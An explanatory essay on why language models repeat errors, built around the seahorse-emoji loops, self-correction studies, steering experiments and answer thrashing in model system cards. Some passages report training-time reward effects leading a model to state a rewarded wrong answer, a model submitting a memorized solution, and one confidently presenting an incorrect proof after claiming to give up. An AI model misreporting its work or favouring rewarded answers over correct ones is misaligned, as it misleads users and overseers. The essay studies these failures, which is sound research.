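Either copying or inference could explain this agreement. The companies train their models on much of the same web text, including the same false claims and list of real emoji. More accurate models might agree more because they reproduce that text more closely, or because they draw the same reasonable inferences from it.

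Copying is slightly easier to rule out with forecasts, since a model can't copy a false report of something that hasn't happened yet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and 0.78 after removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models may still have copied an expectation that was common among people.

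The correlation does show how little an extra model adds. If k forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. For the three models this is about 1.2. For three people with a correlation of 0.2, it is about 2.1. Three chatbots that all confirm a seahorse emoji are thus not much better than one, whichever way they came by the error.

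### A two-by-two test with missing emoji

The seahorse emoji error doesn't show whether models copied it from people or inferred it, because a seahorse emoji is plausible and many people have claimed that one exists. A better test would separately vary how plausible an emoji is and how often people claim it exists. A drainpipe could serve as an implausible example, since it has no emoji and few people would expect one.

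| Missing emoji | If models only copy | If models only infer | If they do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much folklore, high plausibility: seahorse | Yes | Yes | Yes, most often |
| Little folklore, high plausibility: dragonfly | No | Yes | Often yes |
| Much folklore, low plausibility: drainpipe, after training on invented posts | Yes | No | Sometimes yes |
| Little folklore, low plausibility: drainpipe, without the posts | No | No | No |

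Natural examples for the third row are hard to find, since people rarely misremember an emoji that nobody would expect. Researchers could create the folklore themselves by using Slocum and colleagues' method to train an open model on invented posts about a drainpipe emoji. The last row tests for a general bias towards answering "yes".

With many emoji of each kind, researchers could fit the equation

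log-odds of "yes" = a + bF + cP + dFP

where F is 1 for much folklore and 0 for little, and P does the same for plausibility. Copying alone predicts that b is positive and c is zero, while inference alone predicts the reverse. If both operate, b and c should both be positive. A positive d would mean that folklore has more effect when the emoji is plausible, as the results of Slocum and colleagues suggest.

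Researchers could measure folklore by counting the documents in an open model's training text that assert the emoji exists, and separately counting those that deny it. To measure plausibility, they could show people the real emoji in a category and ask which others they would expect to find. They should ask the model for a one-word answer, as Vogel did, and include some obscure real emoji in the questions to catch a model that answers no to anything unfamiliar.

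So far the only evidence for the second row is the Reddit user's report of similar trouble with the dragonfly. Unicode has a butterfly, a beetle and a mosquito, so a dragonfly is plausible, and it seems to have had far less folklore than the seahorse. This weakly favours inference. The post was a single screenshot, the user may have tried several animals before finding one that caused trouble, and nobody seems to have asked the same model about a drainpipe for comparison. Know Your Meme records that the post got 13 upvotes in a month, but that measures interest in the chatbot's answer, not how many people remember a dragonfly emoji.

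## When does a model notice its own mistake, and can it recover?

Models that failed to print a seahorse emoji often pointed out within a few words that they had printed something else, but only some then reached the right answer. To self-correct, meaning to repair its own error without being told about it, a model has to detect the error, stop repeating whatever produced it, find a better answer and commit to it. Any of these steps can fail while the others work, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

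### Four steps in one transcript

One of Qwen3 Max's replies in SeahorseBench contains all four steps. The model said yes and gave a horse face emoji, then stated that this was a horse. It then offered a seal, a second horse, a tropical fish and an otter, and rejected each one immediately. It therefore noticed every mistake, with one small slip: it called the second horse a "horse face", although that emoji shows the whole animal.

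The model took much longer to stop. Each rejection applied only to the emoji just printed, and the reply continued as if the right one existed. After the otter, the model wrote that it had been joking, printed the horse's face again, and then presented four animals as "the real deal", including three it had already rejected.

The reply improved when the model dropped that assumption and wrote that Unicode had no seahorse emoji. No search result or new fact came before the change. Perhaps listing the four animals made it easier to conclude that none was a seahorse, or perhaps sampling happened to produce a word that led to that conclusion. The model then kept to this answer and repeated it under the heading "Final Answer", but added that the emoji might arrive in "Emoji 16.0 or later", although 16.0 had come out months before the date the reply gave as current.

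Other runs failed at different steps. Kimi K2 kept printing the same horse's face, wrote "this is getting repetitive", and carried on. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-20b wrote in one run that it was stuck and in another "I'm going insane", and each time it followed this with another dolphin. So a model can describe its own loop without leaving it. Anthropic uses the term "answer thrashing" for a similar pattern, in which a model keeps writing an answer that its reasoning has rejected. Kimi K2 didn't stick to its correct answer in the run where it denied that the emoji existed and then claimed that a 2023 update included one. *AhaPro* (2026), a test built on picture puzzles, also includes a case in which a model reaches a better line of reasoning and then abandons it. A grader who checks only the final answer would miss that the model had been closer to the right one.

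Endless repetition may have little to do with the seahorse emoji itself. In *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists, such as the 88 constellations or the 151 original Pokémon. The models fell into repetition in up to 95% of cases, sometimes because they began giving the same answer for every entry. Rewording the request didn't prevent this, nor did most changes to the sampling settings. The constellations all exist, so a model can loop even when correct answers are available. If Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-20b have a similar fault, fixing it would end their loops, but they would still wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether the emoji exists.

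### Early findings, from 2023

Researchers first worried about models that defended their errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third were about whether a number was prime, a third about whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and a third about whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models nearly always answered "Yes" or "No" first and then justified it. For example, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 was not prime and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677. In a separate conversation, it correctly said that 13 was not a factor of 9677.

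Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications when it saw them in a new conversation, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These rates may somewhat overstate how well the models recognize their mistakes, because the right answer to the follow-up questions was always no, and a model inclined to say no would score well. Including some true claims, such as real factors of other numbers, would have tested for this bias.

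Zhang and colleagues think the opening word causes the trouble. They chose questions that these models couldn't work out before writing the first word of a reply. Once that word is written, the rest of the reply has to support it to be coherent. Higher sampling temperatures didn't help.

The seahorse replies show a similar commitment, but only to part of the answer. The models retracted the horse emoji but still claimed that a seahorse emoji exists. In the exchange that Futurism published, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that its attempts had failed because it didn't display emoji reliably, which accounts for the wrong emoji without retracting the claim that the right one exists. That claim is much harder to check than a factor of 9677, because the text shows the wrong animal but not what Unicode contains.

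In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether asking a model to review its answers would improve them. The model answered a question, criticized its answer and answered again, without any outside information. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on school mathematics and from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about common sense. GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, or 13 fewer correct answers out of 200.

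On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer. It replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones, so it apparently couldn't tell which answers were wrong. On the common-sense questions, where several options sound relevant, Huang and colleagues suggest that the request for a review itself pushed the model towards a different option.

Earlier studies reported large gains from self-correction because the researchers used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. This way, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions. But each question has five options, so replacing every wrong answer with a random untried one would reach about 88% in two tries. Most of that gain could therefore have come from the researchers telling the model when to stop.

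Huang and colleagues also found that taking the most common of nine separate answers worked better on mathematics problems than having copies of a model debate over nine responses (88.2% against 83.0%). But voting can't help if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, as GPT-5 did about the seahorse emoji when Vogel required a one-word reply.

### The same error in a user's message

A model that doesn't correct an error may lack the necessary knowledge, or it may fail to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error in either the model's reply or the user's message. In the first version, Tsui wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "The answer is 3" when asked what 1 + 1 is, and let the model continue. In the second, the user's message contained the same words, and the model began a new reply. The only difference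 was in the markers showing who had written the words, and therefore where the model's turn began. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, it must be able to do the arithmetic.

The benchmark has three sets of problems. The first has 286 trivial questions about sums, neighbouring letters of the alphabet and which of two numbers is larger. The second has 1,313 worked solutions to school mathematics problems, into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake. The third has 448 solutions to harder problems, with mistakes that models had made themselves. Tsui tested 14 open models that don't write out their reasoning first, and counted how often they reached the correct final answer.

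| Problems | Error in the model's own reply | Same error in the user's message | Own reply, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui summarizes the gap as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on own errors / accuracy on the user's errors)

For the school mathematics averages in the table, the blind spot is 1 − 18.3/88.1, or about 79%. The average across models and problem sets was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. It did worst on the trivial questions, where it corrected 99.7% of the user's errors but only 42.7% of those in its own reply.

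Adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Part of the effect may come from forcing the reply to continue. In Tsui's example of 1 + 1, the model ended its turn right after the 3, so it had no chance to correct the error. Testing a neutral word such as "So" would show how much of the gain comes from continuing and how much from the suggestion that something is wrong. The benchmark contains only wrong answers, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this could hurt accuracy.

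Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In most of the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, at least half of the example replies contained no words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on", because people who write or rate examples prefer polished answers. In two sets of reasoning written by models, the median reply contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of these reasoning examples, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Hardly any of the examples were about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than the missing facts.

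The ratio also falls if a model gets worse at correcting users, and on school mathematics the trained model corrected 55.6% of users' errors, down from 65.2%. But most of the change was real improvement, since the model corrected 36.3% of the errors in its own replies, up from 1.9%. Models that had already trained on long reasoning had little or no blind spot. One of them, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, was slightly better at correcting its own errors than users' errors on school mathematics.

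Tsui also found part of the cause inside two small models. Tsui averaged the difference between hidden states in the two versions, which gave a direction that apparently represents whose turn the error is in. Subtracting that direction while Llama 3.1 8B processed an error in its own reply raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 31.4%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. "Wait" barely moved the hidden states along this direction, so it must work another way.

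The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted, many of them far below the models' normal ability, so it doesn't show that models could fix most of their real mistakes. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as if a user had made them. The models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on how many they could have caught, but it suggests that lack of knowledge is a larger part of the problem for real errors than for inserted ones.

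Qwen2.5 7B printed a sauropod emoji and carried on without correcting it, but it may have been able to recognize the mistake. In Tsui's tests on school mathematics, the model corrected 89.5% of errors in users' messages but 19.0% of errors in its own replies. Researchers could apply the method here by pasting the emoji reply into a user's message and checking whether the model objects and, if so, whether it objects only to the emoji or also to the "yes".

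### When something keeps pushing the model off course

Tsui's inserted errors happen once, but with the missing seahorse emoji, whatever led the model to a horse the first time is still there when it tries again. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied a closer case in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models how to do ordinary things, such as add fractions or organize a closet, while strengthening a feature for an unrelated topic at every token. They set the strength so that the first attempt would score about 30 out of 100.

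When researchers strengthened a feature for body positions in Llama 3.3 70B, the model answered a question about probability with remarks on standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, though with a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B openly started again in 7.4% of 4,877 replies and improved its answer in 3.8%. The other four models, a smaller Llama and three versions of Gemma 2, improved their answers in fewer than 1%. Without the interference, none of the models restarted in 7,892 replies. These counts cover only explicit restarts, not replies that drifted back to the subject without comment.

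McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model restarted because it detected the interference in its hidden states or just because it was processing its own off-topic text. They switched the interference off and gave the same model the beginnings of replies that had gone off course as the start of its own reply. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on how much text they supplied, compared with 2% to 3% for the model under interference on the same questions. The visible text is therefore enough to trigger a restart. About 95% of these restarts improved the answer, compared with only about half when the interference continued.

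This fits the seahorse loops, in which a model can reject the horse emoji it has just printed and then run into the same obstacle on its next attempt. But at least 86% of cases had no restart even in the easy condition, so a model may not react even to an obvious departure from the subject.

The model's hidden states do change around a correction. In 146 successful episodes, the researchers followed 26 features they had linked to mismatches between questions and answers. These features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in replies that needed no correction, and their activity declined after the restart. Other features, related to apologizing and backtracking, became more active as the correction approached. Setting the 26 features to zero reduced the share of improved answers from 3.8% to 2.8%, while doing the same to other features with similar activity did not reduce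 it. The 26 features are probably not a clean error detector, because about half of them were no more active on off-topic text than on text that fitted the question.

It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after restarting. In 447 episodes, the text after the correction scored 54.5. When the researchers supplied the start of a good answer and let the model continue under interference, the continuation scored 30.4. Without that start, the model scored 8.7. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that on-topic text explains only about half of the recovery. The gap between the first two scores may be smaller than it looks, because they chose the 447 episodes for having improved but did not select the continuations that way.

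An instruction to stop and get back on track when going off-topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but restarts were not much more likely to succeed. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also led to more attempts, with the same success rate. Tsui's training of the same model may also have worked mainly by producing more attempts. More attempts were enough in Tsui's benchmark, where the model could often find the right answer once it tried. They would help much less with the seahorse emoji, because no attempt to print it can succeed.

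### Is "wait" only a habit of style?

Boggia (2026) notes in *Artificial Epanorthosis* that self-correction is an old rhetorical device. Quintilian, the Roman teacher of rhetoric, observed that speakers who pretend to reconsider seem more spontaneous and less calculating. Boggia suspects that models learned the habit from advertising copy and from raters who prefer emphatic answers. Three Claude models used corrections such as "This is not a course. It is a journey" about twice as often in speeches as human orators did, but only a sixth as often in informal answers to questions. Boggia acknowledges that neither difference would be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The study counted phrases of the "not X but Y" kind, so it is only indirect evidence about models' use of "wait".

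d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, give the sceptical view more support. They examined over a million pieces of reasoning from small Qwen2.5 and Llama models as these learned to solve crosswords, mathematics problems and sliding-block puzzles. The models changed strategy partway through in about 6.3% of cases, and the answers in those cases were generally less accurate. The changes didn't become more frequent with training. However, nearly a third of the reasoning came from a model that solved almost none of the sliding-block puzzles, where no change of strategy was likely to help. Hard problems could also cause both the changes and the wrong answers.

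In the same study, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that prompting a model to reconsider can help. When they added "Wait, we need to reconsider" and asked again, focusing on answers the model had been uncertain about, accuracy on mathematics rose by 8.41 percentage points. This is consistent with the results of Huang and colleagues, whose models reviewed all their answers. Uncertain answers are more likely to be wrong, so reviewing them gives the model fewer chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

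"Wait" can also serve different purposes within one piece of reasoning. *Oops, Wait* (2026) compares the position of each "wait" with the point where the probability of the answer suddenly jumps. The word tends to introduce a new idea before the jump, but after it the model has usually reached its answer and is only checking or restating it. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) argues that words like this can cause redundant checking, and that models reason more efficiently without them.

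Adding "wait" changed the final answers in Tsui's experiment, so the claim that the word is only style is too strong. Boggia similarly points out that the phrase can work by making other continuations more likely, even if nothing in the model corresponds to a change of mind. But the word is poor evidence that a correction has happened. In the seahorse loops, "Wait, no — that's a unicorn" contains a true observation, while other such phrases introduce only another horse. Counting how often a model writes "wait" would treat these cases as the same.

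### Reasoning first, or looking it up

A model that writes its reasoning before its answer doesn't have to contradict an opening "yes" to correct itself, unless the reasoning also begins with one. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their questions, the models answered every senator question correctly and got at most 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. The mistakes that remained still led to further mistakes. In about 95% of the cases that GPT-4 got wrong, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

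In a SeahorseBench transcript, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning repeats the question and then states that the likely answer is yes. It proposes several times to recall the official emoji list, but never lists the animals on it and returns to the dolphin instead. OpenAI's o3, which answered no in one of Opper's polls, did list the sea creatures. Both models wrote more than a bare answer, but only o3 included facts that could count against "yes".

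More reasoning also helps with some errors more than others. A model can check whether 13 divides 9677 by doing the division, which requires no new information, but it can't calculate whether Unicode includes a seahorse emoji. If the model learned the correct fact in training, reasoning may help it recall that fact, but if it learned the wrong one, more reasoning may only repeat the error in more detail.

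Know Your Meme reports a theory by the blogger Jasper Hajonides van der Meulen that the question looked so simple that ChatGPT answered it without reasoning or searching the web. This is plausible for those early failures. Search can supply facts that reasoning can't, which may be why Gemini and Meta AI gave heise online the correct answer. Boggia likewise argues that self-correction becomes a real ability only when it relies on something concrete, such as a retrieved fact or a tool's result. Tsui's results suggest one exception, since "Wait" added no new facts and still helped, but in that benchmark the models already had the knowledge to fix most of the errors.

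The official emoji list would be a better check than a general web search, which can also return pages by people who remember a seahorse emoji. Getting the model to check at all is harder than choosing a source. A rule that triggers a search only when the model is uncertain, like the one d'Aliberti and Ribeiro used for reconsideration, would probably fail here, because a model that always answers "Yes" shows little uncertainty. It would be better to trigger the search when the model rejects an emoji it has just written, since searching then would be less wasteful than trying a third or fourth animal.

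## What happens when a learned answer overrides evidence or calculation?

During training, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that a triangle had an area of 24 cm² but kept writing that it was 48. Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing and includes parts of the transcript in the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and safety. The behaviour resembles a seahorse loop, except that the right answer was an ordinary number that the model could write and sometimes did.

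### A triangle with two areas

The last step of the problem was to solve −½S = −12, where S is the area. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives 24. The model first wrote 48 with a tick beside it, then checked the multiplication and confirmed that the answer was 24, but still gave 48 as its final answer. It immediately wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident". It then apologized, gave 48 again, wrote in capital letters that the answer was 24, and suggested that a demon had possessed it.

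After all this reasoning, the model's short reply was still inconsistent. It correctly derived S = 24, then gave the area as 48 in the next line. The model could detect the error and find the right answer, but it couldn't stop repeating the wrong one or settle on the right one. A calculator would not have helped, because the calculation was already correct.

Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems where the training answer key was wrong. In this case, the model had received a higher reward for answering 48 than for answering 24. If scoring depends only on the final answer, a model can calculate 24, state 48 and still receive the full reward. It can therefore learn to answer 48 to this problem without learning any false mathematics. It also keeps its ability to multiply correctly, because correct multiplication still earns rewards on other problems.

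Evidence from the model's hidden states supports this explanation. Anthropic traced the answer back to a "say 48" feature with an attribution graph, which shows the features that contributed to an output. The feature was already active while the model was processing the problem statement, before it had calculated anything. Anthropic also applied an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's hidden states in words, to a token in the problem statement. The oracle described a classic geometry problem with a standard answer of 48.

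The feature's early activity is the more convincing finding, because an oracle could give a plausible but wrong description. Both findings come from a single transcript. A stronger test would be to suppress the "say 48" feature and see whether the model then answered 24. Researchers could also train two copies of a model on the same problems, with only the answer key for a few problems differing between them, and check whether thrashing appeared on those few.

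An example with invented numbers shows how a model can have the right answer available and still give the wrong one. Suppose the model is about to state the area and only two tokens have a non-negligible probability. The calculation gives "24" a score of 3, and memorization gives "48" a score of 5. At a temperature of 1, the probability of 48 is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. If detecting the mistake raises the score of 24 to 4, the probability of 48 falls to about 73%. In five independent attempts, the model would then have a 79% chance of writing 24 at least once, but its final answer is a separate draw and would still have a 73% chance of being 48.

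Anthropic did not see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and doesn't expect it to be common outside training. But the model could still give wrong answers without getting caught in these loops. If someone asked only for the area of this triangle, the model might reply 48 with no calculation to contradict it and no sign of trouble.

### From wrong answers to memorized sequences

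Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported answer thrashing in other situations, including on variable names in code. Variable names have no answer key, so wrong answer keys are only part of the explanation, and Anthropic now suggests that memorized sequences in general can cause the behaviour. A sequence could become memorized because it earned a reward or because it was very common in the training text.

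The card gives one numerical example of this and one from code. In the numerical example, according to *Answer Thrashing*, a web page that summarizes the card, the model repeatedly wrote "81.0 mW" when its reasoning pointed to 405 or 810 milliwatts. In the code example, it tried to write "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but produced "UseFieldNameByDefault", and commented "I literally cannot help myself".

The numerical example is less clear-cut than the triangle, because the model had apparently not settled on one right answer. The code example fits the idea of a memorized sequence well. Both names begin with "Use", so the model could start the intended name and then switch to a more familiar continuation. If so, the error should become less common when the intended name begins differently, which would be easy to test by renaming the variable.

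Anthropic estimates that answer thrashing occurs in roughly one in 10,000 training transcripts, and that it is about 70% less common in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. If the first figure is for Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 would be about one in 3,000. In most cases, the model still completes its task or gives the right answer in the text that the user would see. Occasionally it gives up and returns an empty result, such as a list with no entries. The triangle transcript ended in a wrong answer, so it is probably worse than a typical case, at least for the newer model.

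A memorized answer can also replace the model's own work without visible conflict. On one problem in SWE-bench, a set of coding tasks from real projects, Mythos Preview built and tested its own solution. It then seemed to recall the official solution and submitted code with exactly the same helper functions. The memorized answer was correct, so there was no error for the model to detect. Memorized answers may therefore replace a model's work more often than thrashing occurs, because thrashing appears only when the memorized answer is wrong and the model detects the error.

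### Readings of emotion during the loops

Anthropic also looked for representations of emotion in Opus 4.6's hidden states and found that a feature for panic and anxiety was active in cases of answer thrashing. The feature was also active in much long reasoning that expressed no distress, and Anthropic estimates that it played a real part in about 0.5% of training episodes. Thrashing seems to be far rarer than that, so the feature can't be used to detect it. Another feature, for self-deprecating remarks about slips of the tongue or typing mistakes, was active in many of the thrashing transcripts.

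Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's readings over 40 examples. The representations of "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the loop, and returned to normal once the model recovered. Those of "safe", "content" and "calm" followed the opposite pattern.

These readings are hard to interpret because the transcripts are full of angry words. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that such representations can affect behaviour but also respond to the surface meaning of the text. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect exclamations like "AAGGH". Exclamations are less likely to explain the sharp rise at the first wrong answer, since complaints normally come after the error. That rise suggests that the hidden states reflect the mismatch almost as soon as the wrong answer becomes part of the input.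 Researchers could compare these cases with ordinary slips that a model corrects calmly. If the same representations rose there too, they would be responding more to the error than to the angry language around it.

In an interview before its release, Opus 4.6 described the phenomenon as "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it". But Anthropic had shown drafts of the system card to some of the copies it interviewed, so the model may have been restating the card's explanation.

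### Later models and a broader category

Anthropic's later system cards track a related but broader behaviour called sustained uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, counts a transcript if the model commits to an answer and then changes it at least ten times. In one example, the model switched between 1/3 and 2/5 for a probability 30 times before settling on one.

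In answer thrashing, a model writes an answer that it doesn't favour at the time. The triangle example is different, because Opus 5 wrote the answer it favoured and then came to favour another. It had found two defensible readings of the question, and no calculation could decide between them. Opus 4.8 changed its mind in a similar way while deciding which local network names some code should accept, repeatedly declaring its choice "FINAL" before reconsidering.

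The rates also suggest that sustained uncertainty and answer thrashing are mostly separate problems. Early in the training of Opus 4.8, sustained uncertainty appeared in more than 10% of transcripts, about a thousand times the estimate for answer thrashing. For Opus 5, it never exceeded 4%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports the lowest rate of any model measured. These declines don't show that answer thrashing has become rarer since April, because it is too small a category for a change in it to affect the total much.

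Anthropic's explanations have also become more cautious. In June, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 was more prone to bursts of frustration than to prolonged uncertainty, and Anthropic was still unsure of the root cause. For Mythos 5.1, it estimated that broken or impossible tasks caused only about 1% of the distress and the rest arose on tasks that were hard to do or check. Wrong answer keys may therefore play a small part now, although Anthropic may not have counted every problem with a wrong key as broken, because such problems look normal to the model.

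### How this differs from the seahorse loop

In both loops, a model writes something wrong, flags it as wrong and then makes another error. The output-layer explanation of the seahorse loop is that the model prints the nearest available emoji because no token matches its internal representation. In the triangle case, a token for the right answer exists, but a learned habit makes another token more likely.

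The two explanations predict different results from the same intervention. Suppressing whatever favours the wrong answer in the triangle case should let the model write 24, whereas suppressing the "horse" feature in the seahorse case would probably just produce a fish. Each new attempt at the triangle also has some chance of producing 24, but no attempt can produce a seahorse emoji, because none exists. The model needs to keep the result it has already worked out for the triangle, but it can get out of the seahorse loop only by dropping the claim that the emoji exists.

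These causes also need different fixes. A developer who finds the wrong answer key can correct it and retrain the model. The false belief in a seahorse emoji has no single entry to correct. Memorized variable names fall between these cases because they come from particular sequences, but those sequences may occur in thousands of files and are correct in most of them.

Two other transcripts in the Mythos Preview card are closer to the seahorse case, because no attempt could succeed in them either. In one, the model needed to run commands to answer a simple question, but the tool for running them returned no output. It tried 847 times, with increasingly strange workarounds such as writing its results as file names, and then spent the last stretch drafting an apology. In the other, the model was asked to prove an inequality that can't be proved. It soon recognized that the problem was underspecified,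 but tried anyway, and kept trying after it claimed to have given up. Eventually it settled on a trivial case, returned to it 56 times and confidently presented an incorrect proof.

These two endings resemble those of the seahorse transcripts, where some models admit that no seahorse emoji exists and others finish by confidently stating something false. They also show that long, fruitless loops don't require a false memory, since a model that has learned to persist can get stuck on any task where persisting doesn't help.

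### Three-legged birds and five-legged mammals

The evidence against a learned answer can also be in a picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five image-reading models on counting the legs in pictures of birds with three legs and mammals with five. The models were right 2.12% of the time on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro miscounted the legs in every picture. It was also right about 2% of the time on altered logos of shoe and car brands, and 10% on flags with a changed number of stars or stripes. The study's seven tasks also covered chess pieces, optical illusions and patterned grids, and the models did poorly on six of the seven.

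The paper concludes that the models rely mostly on memorized knowledge and hardly inspect the legs. The low scores are consistent with this, but they don't show whether a model detects the third leg and still gives the usual number, or fails to detect the leg at all. There is some sign that models miss the leg. Accuracy was slightly lower for birds (1.01%) than for mammals, and the paper suggests that this is because birds' legs are thinner and harder to detect.

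Testing models on an imaginary animal would help separate the two causes. If models could count five legs on a creature with no usual number, but not on a dog with legs of the same size and shape, their knowledge about dogs would be the likely cause. Researchers could also ask a model to mark the position of every leg before giving a total. A model that marked five legs and then answered "four" would be making much the same mistake as Opus 4.6 made with the triangle.

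Newer results are mixed. Kimi-K3 often accepted a new face in Bao and colleagues' doctored photographs even though it had rejected the same face shown alone, so poor perception can't explain all of its errors.

Memorized answers did not seem to override the evidence in one test on charts. Anthropic found that most of the questions and answers in CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, were in its training data. It therefore altered 100 items so that the correct answer changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. If they had been repeating memorized answers, they should have scored lower.

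The chart result doesn't contradict the other two, because the priors differ greatly in strength. A model may have seen a particular chart question a few times, but it has read about four-legged dogs far more often. Some of the chart questions also had changes in wording, which a model may notice more easily than a small change to an image.

Models seldom have reason to loop after a wrong answer about a picture. If a model prints a horse emoji when it meant to print a seahorse, the mistake is visible in its output. But if it writes that a bird has two legs, the sentence looks fine, and the model could find a mistake only by checking the picture again. Errors in counting a bird's legs may therefore be harder for a model to catch than errors about the triangle, even though they involve no struggle.

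### Quotations with a changed ending

An older experiment put the contrary evidence in the prompt. It won an award in 2022 from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Models had to repeat famous quotations with altered endings exactly as the prompt gave them. Small models copied the altered versions well, but larger ones more often restored the famous ending, perhaps because only they had memorized it.

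The early TruthfulQA results showed the same pattern, but it didn't hold for every task in the contest as models grew further. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested a larger model on the eleven winning tasks, and on six of them scores fell with model size and then rose again. So a stronger memory may cause errors until a model also becomes good enough at following the instruction.

Misquotations could be used for a version of this test with shared false memories. One prompt could ask a model to copy Darth Vader's real line, "No, I am your father". If the model wrote "Luke" instead of "No", a popular error would have overridden the correct text in the prompt. A second prompt could ask for an exact copy of the misquotation. A model that changed it to the real line would also be disobeying the instruction, even though the real line is accurate. Comparing the two error rates would show whether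 the popular wording or the real one overrides the prompt more often.

The cases differ in where the learned answer comes from and in how easily the model can see that it is wrong.

| Case | Source of the prior | Form of the contrary evidence | Does the model recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji | People's claims, or inference from other emoji | The wrong animal in the model's own reply | Sometimes, by concluding that the emoji doesn't exist |
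| Area of a triangle (Opus 4.6) | Rewards for a wrong answer | The model's own calculation | Not in the published transcript |
| Variable names (Mythos Preview) | Probably memorized sequences | The mismatch with the name the model was trying to write | Usually, judging by answer thrashing as a whole |
| Altered animals (2025) | The usual number of legs | An extra leg in the picture | Rarely, with 2.12% of answers correct |
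| Doctored photographs (Kimi-K3) | The famous original | A different face in the picture | Often not, with the original person named in 62.1% of responses |
| Altered quotations (2022) | The famous wording | The changed wording in the prompt | Small models mostly copied correctly, larger ones less often |

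## Do these cases reveal what a model believes?

Claude Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 to the triangle problem but also kept rejecting that answer, so it would be odd to say that the model believed it. GPT-5 showed no such conflict about the seahorse emoji. When Vogel required a one-word reply, the model answered every time that the emoji existed. Whether GPT-5 believed this depends partly on what a belief is.

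### Behaviour, representation or role

Behavioural accounts treat a belief as a stable pattern of action. Someone who believes that a shop is open says so, walks there and brings money. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that it makes sense to attribute beliefs to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses the word "belief" for models in a similar sense. On this view, a model that believes there is a seahorse emoji should do more than answer "yes" when asked whether one exists. It should also give the same answer when the question is reworded and rely on that answer in other tasks. For example, if an aquarium asks which of its animals need custom icons because they have no emoji, the model should leave out the seahorse.

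Decision theorists measure the strength of a person's belief through choices. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a payment rule for this. Someone who announces a probability x for a claim receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. If the person's real degree of belief is p, the expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

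The slope of this expression is 2(p − x), so the payment is highest when x equals p, which is the honest answer. But a language model can't receive the money, and money may not influence its answers. A developer could score replies with the same rule in training, but the training would change the model whose beliefs the developer wanted to measure.

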